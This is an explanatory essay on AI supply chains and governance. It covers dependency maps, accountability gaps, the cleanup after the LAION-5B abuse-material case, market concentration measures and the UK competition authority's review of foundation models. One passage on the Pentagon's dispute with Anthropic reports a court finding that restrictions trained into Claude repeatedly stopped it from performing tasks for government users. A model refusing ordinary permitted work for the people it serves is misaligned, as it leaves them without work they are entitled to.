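# The foundation model supply chain as a framing for AI governance

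## What the AI supply chain is and why it matters for responsibility

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations and components that produce and deliver an AI product. Few firms build such a product alone. Most start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The firm that trained the model usually needed other people's data, chips and data centres. Researchers and regulators study the supply chain to find out who depends on whom and who should be held responsible when something goes wrong.

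In *Ecosystem Graphs*, a Stanford-led project to map such dependencies, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) traced the supply chain of an image editor from 2023. People take photographs, and they or others upload them to the web. LAION, a non-profit group, selects images from a large web scrape called Common Crawl, filters out problematic content and releases the result as a dataset, LAION-5B. Two German universities and the company Runway filter that dataset again and use it to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 256 Nvidia A100 data-centre chips. Another company, Stability AI, replaces the component that processes text prompts with one that processes pictures. The adapted model, Stable Diffusion Reimagine, produces variations on an image. Stability AI offers it to the public on a site called Clipdrop, where someone can upload a photo of a room and see it with the furniture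 rearranged.

The photographs are the data, and the chips and the running time on them are the compute. Stable Diffusion is the model. Hosting means running a model on servers so that others can use it over a network, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The editing tool on Clipdrop is the application. "Upstream" means closer to the raw inputs and "downstream" means closer to the end user. The terms are relative, so Stability AI is downstream of the universities and upstream of the person with the photo.

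Bommasani and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion was already in litigation when they wrote, over whether the use of LAION's images and the model's output infringe the rights of the people who made the original images. A photographer with that complaint could bring it against LAION, which collected the images; the universities and Runway, which trained the model on them; or Stability AI, which offered a product to customers.

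"Supply chain" differs from two related terms, "value chain" and "AI stack". "Value chain" describes the same sequence in terms of who adds value and who captures it. It is the preferred term of the UK competition authority and in much writing on the EU's AI Act. The "AI stack" is the set of layers (chips, cloud, data, models, applications) without the links between particular firms. A diagram of the stack shows models and applications, but it does not show that Microsoft depended on OpenAI because its Bing search engine depended on GPT-4. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites several works that distinguish supply chains from value chains, but many other writers use the two terms interchangeably.

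### Where the image of a chain fails

AI production often does not run in one direction from a clear start to a clear end, as the word "chain" implies. An application such as Google Search would be expected to come at the end. In the Stanford account, however, Search drew on a Google language model called MUM and also supplied retrieved information to Sparrow, an experimental dialogue model.

Data also travels back up the supply chain. Clipdrop, for example, asks its users for feedback to improve the system. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how the paying customers of large cloud companies can also become suppliers in a small way, because the companies can test and refine their models on the data those customers send in.

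A firm can also occupy more than one position in the supply chain. In the typical arrangement that Cobbe and colleagues describe, the same provider rents infrastructure to one AI company, sells an AI service to another, and hosts the finished application. The companies involved can also change from one use to the next. For example, a system that detects faces in video may call a second company's service to identify a person, and the result may trigger a third system that raises an alert. If no face appears, those other companies are not involved.

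The AI supply chain is therefore better described as a network with loops. "Upstream" and "downstream" still describe the relation between any two parties well enough, but a rule that assigns duties by position causes problems when it assumes that each firm has only one position.

### How the framing reached policy in 2023

On 8 March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that it needed to pay attention to the emerging AI supply chain (Mądry, 2023, *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*). He gave the example of a company that uses AI in hiring. The company would probably combine models from several vendors rather than build its own system, and those vendors might rely on tools from still other vendors. A base model such as GPT would sit at the top of the chain. This arrangement makes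 economic sense because very few organisations can afford to train a base model, but almost anyone can afford to build on one.

This worried Mądry for two reasons. First, a flaw in a base model can spread to the tools built on it. If the model is biased against applicants from a particular high school, every hiring tool built on it will probably share that bias, and the school's graduates may struggle to find work anywhere. Second, it may be unclear who is to blame. If the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law finds a company's hiring discriminatory, the fault might lie with the employer, the vendor of the hiring tool, whoever curated the data, or the developer of the base model. Mądry did not say which. He added that the system might fail even though everyone involved had fulfilled their duty of care. Responsibility is harder to assign in that situation than in an ordinary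 negligence case, where someone was careless.

Mądry gave technical reasons why AI supply chains are harder to manage than those of ordinary software, which also comes in layers from many suppliers. Connecting two AI systems can change how each behaves in ways nobody predicted. Their training data may overlap without anyone knowing, so that their errors coincide. AI systems also lack reliable performance guarantees that the next builder could depend on. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, likewise argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy of conventional ones.

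### Many hands and the accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues' paper, published the month after the testimony, starts from the many hands problem, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many people helped produce. Helen Nissenbaum had applied the idea to computing in 1996, when the people involved typically worked for a single organisation, or for a vendor that had bundled other people's components into a finished product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services change the problem, because each supplier keeps control of its own component after the sale.

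One example is exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition for universities. Amazon runs the recognition on its own infrastructure. If the recognition works badly for some group of students, so does the university's exam monitoring. Neither the university nor the software company can inspect the model to find out why, and they may not know which supplier to ask.

Cobbe and colleagues coined the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see who else is involved or what they do. A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties those deal with, but it may be unable to find out about anyone further along. This makes risk assessment, which many AI rules rely on, especially difficult. A proper assessment requires knowing both how the model was made, which the developer knows, and where it will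 operate, which the customer knows. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may withhold the information, probably for commercial reasons; the supplier may not know it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact. A duty to disclose can deal with withheld information, but not with a risk that no supplier knows about. For those risks, only testing the assembled system or monitoring it in use is likely to help.

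AI providers' ignorance of how their services are used is also partly a business decision. They typically make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend to do. Cobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing "know your customer" rules from finance, though they expect these to reveal only one or two more steps of the chain.

Unequal power between companies makes accountability in the AI supply chain harder. A cloud provider with many customers depends little on any one of them, while a small developer may be unable to run its product without the provider. Providers can therefore impose standard contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw a service, and disclaim liability for the results of its use. Cobbe and colleagues saw supply chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which operate at several levels and in many markets at once. Companies can also move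 parts of production, such as labelling training data, to countries where wages are low and legal protection is weak.

The paper makes a conceptual argument from legal analysis and examples. It does not measure how much of their supply chains real firms can see, and it states that it offers no concrete fixes. It also does not hold everyone in a chain equally responsible, because some actors supply only supporting services that make no meaningful difference to the outcome. How the law should divide duties among the other actors is a separate dispute.

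### How engineers come to see harm as someone else's job

While Cobbe and colleagues describe what firms cannot see, Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, asked the people who build the components what they think they are responsible for examining. They interviewed 27 AI practitioners in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa, including university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies. All but one were men. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from earlier participants. Most interviews lasted about an hour and followed a loose set of questions, and the researchers met weekly to compare emerging themes. They published the journal version in *Big Data & Society* in 2023.

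The interviewees mostly acknowledged that AI can do harm, but they nearly always saw dealing with it as a job for someone outside their own team. A researcher who worked on a general method for optimising models saw endless possible uses for it and had no worries about his own project. Another participant compared his position to making the equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and held the client who deploys the service ultimately responsible. Even a technical lead who worked closer to end users, at a company building virtual-reality software for defence clients, was glad that program managers stood between him and the customers.

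Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Programmers have good reason to work this way, since nobody can understand every detail of a large system at once. But modularity also makes it professionally acceptable to ignore whatever lies outside the module, including the people the finished product affects. Pressure to grow makes this worse. One participant knew his current clients well but expected to lose track of them once there were ten thousand.

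Widder and Nafus found engineers dividing up responsibility as though AI components were modular, but Mądry told Congress that the components do not behave that way because they interact and share hidden flaws.

The interviews also contain counterexamples. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using its software unethically. A team was asked to build "object tracking" for a garment factory, and videos showed people working there from six in the morning to nine at night. The team realised that the system would report workers for resting, and neglected the project until the client went away. In these cases, people acted when they had seen the use for themselves or feared for a reputation. Widder and Nafus therefore favour working relationships between firms over checklists, which assume that an engineer can foresee every use. They call this a move from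 "supply chain" to "value chain" thinking. By "value chain" they mean collaboration, and they show little of the interest that competition economists take in who captures the profit.

The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because they covered twenty-seven people recruited partly through personal contacts. They also took place before ChatGPT brought wide news coverage of the harms of language models. But they do show that an engineer can have all the information about downstream use and still regard it as another department's concern, a problem that better documentation would not fix.

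### The older meaning of "supply chain risk"

Defence procurement uses similar terms for a different problem, the risk that a supplier might compromise the buyer. Congress passed a law on this risk in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a source if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. A broader procurement statute followed in 2018, and its definition of the risk covers manipulation by "any person".

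In 2026 the Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions, each under a different statute.

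The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, held that the designation under the older law was illegal. The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. She reasoned that the definition concerns covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Neither side disputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems.

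On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 statute. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found ample support for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk the statute covers. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract permitted Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the department had acted over the refused contract term and not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness,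 according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The two meanings of supply chain conflict here. Widder and Nafus worried about upstream developers who disclaim any say over how others use their work. Anthropic insisted on having a say, and the appeals court saw the limits Anthropic had built into Claude as part of what made the company a risk to its customer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree. At that point the court had not yet decided, and the exclusion under the 2018 statute remained in force.

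## Stanford's maps of the supply chain

The path from web photographs to Clipdrop's image editor is a small part of Ecosystem Graphs, a public database that Bommasani and colleagues launched in March 2023. They meant it to answer practical questions, such as which video models a start-up may build on commercially, or where a user who finds a bug in an AI product can report it. They also wanted to see which organisations hold power over others.

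### How Ecosystem Graphs works

The database is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an asset, which the researchers label as a dataset, a model or an application. Each arrow is a dependency, meaning that someone needed the first asset to build the second. One arrow runs from LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion, and another from Stable Diffusion to Stable Diffusion Reimagine. Whoever adds an asset lists what it was built from, and the software draws the arrows from those lists. This is easier than working forwards, because nobody can list in advance everything that other people will build on a model.

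Every asset also has an "ecosystem card", which gives basic facts such as the developer and the release date. The card describes how the developer made the asset, including any quality checks and, for a model, the resources used to train it. It also gives the licence, the prohibited uses, and whether the developer monitors use or accepts reports of problems. Compute appears only on these cards, because chips and data centres are not assets in their own right. The graph therefore cannot show that rival developers all depend on Nvidia.

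On 16 March 2023 the graph held 262 assets (64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications) from 63 organisations, joined by 356 dependencies. By 2024 it had grown to 568 assets from 117 organisations. The number of models had nearly tripled, to 359, but coverage had grown slowest for applications, the part of the chain the public uses directly, with only 97 recorded.

Bommasani and colleagues chose the assets by hand. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, had more than 150,000 models, too many to document. The researchers picked assets that were prominent, had an outsized effect or represented a wider class. They merged near-identical assets, such as the different sizes of a model family, into one point. Counts from the graph therefore reflect the researchers' judgement as well as the state of the industry. English-language media had also missed some Korean models,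 and South Korean officials contacted the researchers to help add them.

Some assets are hubs, with many arrows leading out of them. The Pile, an open collection of text, is a hub because many developers train on it after filtering it in their own ways. ChatGPT became another as companies built products on it. Mądry's worry about shared flaws applies most strongly to hubs, so an auditor with limited time could sensibly start with them.

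The arrows show only the dependencies that companies make public. OpenAI, for example, disclosed nothing about the training data in its GPT-4 paper. Bommasani and colleagues call assets that must exist but are undisclosed "dark matter". Many firms also advertise products as using generative AI without naming the model. A missing arrow can therefore mean either that there is no dependency or that one exists but isn't publicly known.

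The cards handle gaps more carefully. If an annotator cannot find a piece of information, the entry is "unknown" when the thing must exist and "none" when it may not. Every training run has an emissions figure, even if it is zero, so a missing figure is "unknown". A developer may never have written a model card, a standard summary of a model's uses and performance, so a missing card is "none". Across the whole database, many unknowns suggest secrecy, while many nones suggest that the industry has not yet adopted basic practices.

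### The comparison with car recalls

Bommasani and colleagues argue for the map by comparing AI with cars. When a batch of parts is faulty, established procedures require a recall of the cars that contain them. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has recalled more than 390 million cars since Congress passed the underlying law in 1966. If drivers of several makes report the same failure, investigators can also check whether a shared part is the cause.

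Following the graph's arrows forwards from a bad dataset leads to the models trained on it and then to the products built on those models. Following them backwards from several faulty products may lead to a model or dataset they share.

The recall system for cars also involves more than tracking which car contains which part. The regulator runs a hotline for complaints, explains how it investigates them, and sets minimum standards for parts that affect safety. Bommasani and colleagues found no organisation in AI with a similar role, and no system for reporting harmful incidents. They asked how the developers of Stable Diffusion, the firms that built on it and their users would find out if LAION-5B proved to contain deliberately corrupted data or child sexual abuse material. By the time this version of the question appeared in 2024, such abuse material had already been found in the dataset.

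### What happened after the LAION-5B report

In December 2023, researchers found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The dataset contains links to images and their captions, not the images themselves. LAION immediately took it offline and asked users to delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

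The observatory wanted the response to extend further down the supply chain. Fortune (2023) reported that the observatory called on anyone who had made a training set from LAION-5B to delete the set or have it cleaned. It also called on download sites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, which it had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Then David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why it was still available, and Runway removed it days later, on 29 August 2024. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of research models that it had not actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

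The next day LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned dataset from which it had removed 2,236 links, working with the observatory and child-protection groups in Britain and Canada. Anyone who still held a dataset derived from the old version could, as The Decoder explained, compare it with the new one and delete the same entries, but this was voluntary.

In this case the dependency was public knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues had used it as an example in their own work, and the observatory named Stable Diffusion in its announcement. The delay came about because nobody had both a duty to act and the power to make others act, and a map can't give anyone that duty or power. Google had already found other problems in a LAION dataset that it used to train Imagen, an image generator. It decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit turned up pornography, racist slurs and harmful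 stereotypes, but that decision did not bind anyone else.

Models are also harder to repair than cars. A mechanic can replace a brake, but deleting links from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from the images. David Thiel, who wrote the observatory's report, therefore wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn as well. But taking a model off Hugging Face does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

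### Ecosystem Graphs falls out of date

The UK competition authority used the graph in its review of foundation models, and the AI Index, a widely read annual report on AI, used it too. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues were still updating it weekly and doing most of the work themselves. They doubted they could keep up, since more than 50 new assets had appeared in one week that May. They hoped each major developer would appoint someone to maintain its entries, and suggested that governments might one day make maintenance compulsory.

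The project now appears dormant. Its entries are files in a public GitHub repository belonging to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). CRFM's GitHub page listed the last update as 24 January 2025, and a CRFM listing from March 2026 appears to show no change since.

### From assets to organisations

In November 2026 Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University and five colleagues, two of whom had worked on Ecosystem Graphs, published a successor, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. It maps organisations instead of assets and uses software to collect the data. An arrow might run from a chipmaker to a cloud company, or from an investor to a start-up, so the map includes compute and capital, which Ecosystem Graphs left out. But it loses the detail that a recall would need. It can show that OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, but it does not systematically record which product uses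 which version of a model, or which dataset went into it.

Cen and colleagues began with 36 model developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral and Nvidia. For each company and each month since November 2022, their software searched Google for the company's name with words such as "partnership" or "investment". It collected more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model read each document twice and recorded the two parties, type and direction of every relationship it found.

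The raw output contained about 100,000 relationships. The researchers removed individual people, rivalries, public statements and any organisation that appeared fewer than three times. They also merged reports of the same relationship within a month. This left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links, about 80% of which each rest on a single document. A relationship is counted once for every month in which it is reported, so lasting and newsworthy relationships carry more weight. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, appears in all 48 months.

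To test the language model's accuracy, the researchers checked 50 random relationships by hand. In 45 of them, the article title, both names, the type and the status all matched the source. The researchers could not check four sources, and one relationship had the wrong status. This is a good result, but a sample this small cannot rule out an error rate near one in ten. The researchers also did not check the direction of each link, which any ranking of who is upstream depends on, and their check could not reveal relationships that the search or the language model had missed.

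Google has the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Ranking organisations by who supplies whom gives a different order. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, is furthest upstream, although it is not among the 15 most connected. Government and corporate buyers, such as US federal agencies and Uber, are near the bottom.

Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints by sorting the network into clusters and counting each company's connections outside its own cluster. In compute, Nvidia has 165 such connections and its rival AMD has 48. Part of that lead is probably due to the search method, which started from 36 companies that included Nvidia but not AMD. The count also doesn't measure how easily customers could replace a supplier. TSMC has only 27 connections, and a manufacturer with a handful of customers would rank low even if those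 customers had no alternative.

### How concentrated the network is

For concentration, Cen and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists normally apply to market shares. They take each company's share of the links, $s_i$, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If one company holds everything, the index is 1. If $n$ companies have equal shares, it is $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. The index for compute and hardware is 0.054, and 1/0.054 is about 18. The links in this part of the network, which has 740 companies, are as concentrated as they would be among about 18 companies with equal shares.

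| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| All links between companies | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 |

These shares count reported relationships and ignore their size. Meta's $10 billion cloud contract with Google counts the same as a small trial announced in a press release. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would show more concentration. However, the search design makes concentration look higher, because every query names one of the same 36 companies and so finds more links to them. The figures measure who appears in reported deals, and a competition authority could not use them as market shares.

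The trend over time is harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising because three measures increased between December 2022 and June 2026: the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), the share of links held by the top 10% of companies, and 1/HHI. But by their definition, a higher 1/HHI means links are spread more equally, so unless they mislabelled that measure, its increase indicates falling concentration.

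Growth in the number of companies could explain the conflict. Suppose ten companies have ten links each, and ninety newcomers then arrive with one link each. The top 10% goes from one company with 10% of the links to ten companies with 53%, and the Gini coefficient rises from zero. Yet each of the original companies now has a smaller share, and the HHI falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The number of companies in the real network did grow steadily. The arrival of many small companies therefore fits the reported trends at least as well as the researchers' explanation, that activity among the largest companies is growing faster than activity at the fringe.

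### Circular investment

The dataset also records circular investment, in which money that a company invests may return to it as sales. Nvidia invested in xAI, whose Colossus computing system ran on 100,000 Nvidia chips in late 2024. Oracle invested in the model developer Cohere, which trains its models on Oracle's cloud. Some loops pass through several companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

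Such loops can make demand for a supplier's products look stronger than it is. They also concentrate risk, since a supplier whose customer fails would lose both its investment and its sales. But the links show only that both relationships exist, not that the invested money paid for the purchases. Cen and colleagues accept that some loops are signs of a healthy industry. The sums can also be uncertain. In February 2026, one outlet described a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another reported that a deal for about $20 billion was close.

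### How much developers disclose

Both maps depend on what companies make public, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about upstream resources such as data and compute, about the model itself, and about its downstream use and effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to just over 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

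Part of the fall may come from changes to the test. The team set stricter criteria for several indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and added companies that it had not scored before. Scores also depend on whether companies prepare their own transparency reports, and those that do score considerably higher. Mistral, whose score dropped by 37 points, was one of six companies for which the team had to gather the information itself. But some companies did disclose less than before, including AI21 Labs, which published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

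Developers disclose least about upstream resources. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they earned 46% of the available points for upstream disclosure, compared with 61% for the model and 65% downstream. The index offers a commercial explanation, which is that good documentation makes a model more appealing to customers. In 2025 Wan and colleagues again found developers most opaque about upstream resources, with training data and compute among the worst topics. Midjourney was one of the two lowest scorers, and ABC News lists it among the image generators that drew on LAION's database. If another dataset like LAION-5B proves faulty, outsiders may struggle to find out whether Midjourney used it.

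## The UK competition authority's review of foundation models

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) polices mergers, monopolies and the unfair treatment of consumers. It opened a review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, after a government white paper had asked regulators to consider how they could support AI. The CMA asked whether a company that controls one part of the AI supply chain could use that position to weaken its rivals in another, which was a narrower question than the Stanford researchers had asked.

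The CMA's *AI Foundation Models*, published in September 2023, divides the value chain into three levels: the development of models, their use in other markets such as search and office software, and the experience of consumers. The CMA gathered information from public sources and directly from more than 70 developers, businesses, consumer groups and academics.

The CMA left safety, security, privacy, copyright and human rights to the government and other regulators. A dangerous model would therefore raise no competition concern if its developer had plenty of rivals. This omission matters most for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The CMA valued them as a source of competition and mentioned only in passing that unconstrained use could be unsafe.

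The CMA used Ecosystem Graphs to estimate that developers had released about 160 foundation models since 2018. That number is weak evidence of competition, because it came from a hand-picked list and, as the CMA noted, some of the models were not in use or earning money. By April 2024 the count had passed 330, according to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024). Just over 120 of those models had come out since the previous September. The remaining increase of roughly 50 was presumably older models that the Stanford team had added to the list in the meantime.

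### How control of one link can weaken rivals at another

A developer needs computing power, data, skilled staff and capital. Most developers do not own enough chips to train a model, so they rent them from a cloud provider or partner with one. In 2023 Nvidia was the main supplier of AI chips, and demand far exceeded supply. Larger models also cost much more. The CMA cited an estimated compute cost of $4 million for Meta's LLaMA, which had 65 billion parameters (the adjustable values that store what a model has learned), and $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion. Some of those the CMA consulted worried that large companies would get priority access to the biggest clusters of chips.

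A powerful supplier is a bigger problem when it also competes with its customers. In what the CMA called a non-integrated chain, one firm runs the cloud, another trains the model and a third sells the product, while in a fully integrated chain one firm does all three. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were close to the integrated end, and the CMA cited Cobbe and colleagues for this pattern.

An integrated firm can withhold or limit an input so that customers turn to its own product instead of a rival's. It can also keep supplying the rival but charge enough to take most of what the rival earns. Both strategies depend on the rival having no good alternative supplier.

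Cutting off a rival has a price, because the supplier loses the sale. Suppose a cloud company makes £10 of profit for every customer its rival serves, and would make £30 by serving that customer itself. Refusing to supply the rival pays only if more than a third of the rival's customers come over. In general, it pays when

$$d \times m_d > m_u$$

where $d$ is the share of customers who switch to the supplier's own product, $m_d$ is the profit on each of them and $m_u$ is the profit the supplier gives up on each of the rival's customers. The CMA made the same point in words: a firm with power upstream has more reason to shut out rivals when there is more money to be made downstream.

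Partnerships can have a similar effect without a merger. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google had invested in Anthropic. Each company also supplied cloud computing to the developer it had backed. The CMA was concerned that a powerful partner could impose terms that stopped the other firm from competing with it.

But the CMA did not consider integration or partnerships inherently harmful. A small developer may be able to compete only because a large company provides money and chips. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sold access to models from Anthropic and Stability AI alongside Amazon's own.

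### The outcomes and what they depended on

In the good outcome, several independent developers compete to make the best models, some open and some closed. Businesses can switch between them, and consumers get accurate results and can take their data elsewhere. In the bad outcome, a handful of firms control the leading models, offer them only on closed terms and use them to protect their existing products. Consumers get false information, or chatbot answers that serve a company's commercial interests.

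The CMA did not predict which outcome was more likely, because several things were still uncertain:

- Models might have to keep growing to stay competitive, in which case only the richest firms and their partners could afford to train them. If smaller models were good enough for most uses, many more firms could compete.
- Developers might exhaust the free text and images on the web. Companies with private data would then have an advantage, and it was unclear whether data generated by AI could fill the gap without making later models worse.
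- Developers might stop releasing open models. An academic group had built a model called Alpaca for $600, but only by adapting LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train.
- Feedback from users might improve a model enough to keep its developer permanently ahead. Some of those consulted doubted this, since a model's performance is largely fixed once training ends.
- Customers might find it hard to leave. An assistant that has spent years learning someone's writing style is difficult to give up if a rival would have to start from scratch.

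### Seven principles, later six

The CMA proposed seven principles to steer the market towards the good outcome. They had no legal force of their own.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get compute, data, expertise and capital on fair terms |
| Diversity | Both open and closed models remain available |
| Choice | Businesses have several ways to adopt a model, such as building, adapting or renting one |
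| Flexibility | Customers can switch between models or use several at once |
| Fair dealing | Powerful firms do not unfairly favour their own products or force customers to take them as part of a package |
| Transparency | Businesses and consumers know the risks and limits of what a model produces |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for the output that consumers receive |

The list in the CMA's 2024 update has six headings because flexibility no longer has its own. The change seems minor, since the 2023 report already treated choice and the ability to switch as one issue.

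The accountability principle addresses the many hands problem. The CMA treated this as a matter of incentives, because a developer that faces no consequences for false output has less reason to reduce it. It therefore wanted a way to allocate responsibility among all the firms involved and a way for consumers to get redress.

A deployer must therefore comply with consumer law even when someone else made the model. To do that, it needs reliable information about the model's performance and limits, which usually has to come from the developer. The 2023 report did not settle how to divide responsibility between developer and deployer, which is largely a question of liability law.

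### Was the CMA too cautious?

In *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, the competition lawyers Cowen, Yakhno and Russell called the 2023 report "too indecisive" and argued that the market was already on a path to monopoly. Most developers rented computing power from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, and the only practical alternative was to partner with one of them. OpenAI had also just announced a marketplace for customised versions of its models, which the lawyers thought could lock customers in as social networks had. They wanted rules on data sharing and interoperability (the ability of rival products to work together).

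The CMA argued in its defence that the evidence did not yet exist. It was too early to know how much firms would depend on foundation models, because many were still deciding how to use them, and too early to judge the effect of user feedback. The CMA described its outcomes as stylised possibilities and did not claim that any would occur.

The critics had the better case on compute, where dependence on a few suppliers was already visible. They had less evidence that one company would dominate the market for foundation models.

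The CMA's own tone changed within seven months. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that the authority had begun the work "curious" and now had "real concerns". The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It named three connected risks:

- firms that control critical inputs may restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition;
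- powerful incumbents may use their position in consumer or business markets to distort the choice of AI services;
- partnerships between major firms may strengthen the power they already have along the chain.

### The partnership reviews

The CMA used its merger powers to try to address the risk from partnerships. UK law allows it to review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which can happen well below majority ownership. The CMA examined five AI deals and took none of them to an in-depth investigation.

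Three of the reviews ended in 2024 because the deals fell outside the merger rules. The CMA decided in May that Microsoft had not gained material influence over the French developer Mistral, and in November that Google had not gained such influence over Anthropic. In September, it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review because Anthropic's UK turnover and the two companies' combined share of supply were too small.

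The review of Microsoft and OpenAI ended in March 2025. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained actual control of its policy. Without such a change, the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

The CMA did treat Microsoft's deal with Inflection, another AI developer, as a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA's decision set a useful precedent for deals built around hiring, but it cleared the deal in September because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

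The CMA assessed the effect on competition only in its Inflection decision. In the other four, it decided whether it had jurisdiction, so those decisions are not evidence that the partnerships are harmless.

### Cloud computing and the new digital powers

The CMA also investigated the cloud market after the communications regulator, Ofcom, raised concerns. It closed the investigation in July 2025, finding that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and that customers struggled to switch providers or use more than one. The obstacles included technical incompatibilities and egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of a cloud. Microsoft's licensing terms for using its software on rival clouds also limited choice.

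Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then impose binding rules on how the company conducts that activity. According to SCL's *CMA confirms that Google has strategic market status in search services* (2025), the company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance.

In March 2026 the CMA chose not to use this power on cloud services. Amazon and Microsoft had instead announced steps to lower egress fees and improve interoperability. The law firm Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called the decision surprising and questioned whether the CMA was using its powers enough. By October, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA thought further action was possible. In November it called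 for more evidence from cloud developers.

The CMA went further with Google, designating the company in general search and search advertising in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search. It does not cover Google's Gemini assistant. According to Press Gazette's *Google search AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*, the CMA found that very few people used Gemini as they would a search engine. The owner of the Daily Mail objected that Gemini was central to Google's plan to turn its dominance of search into dominance of AI. The CMA has kept the exclusion under review.

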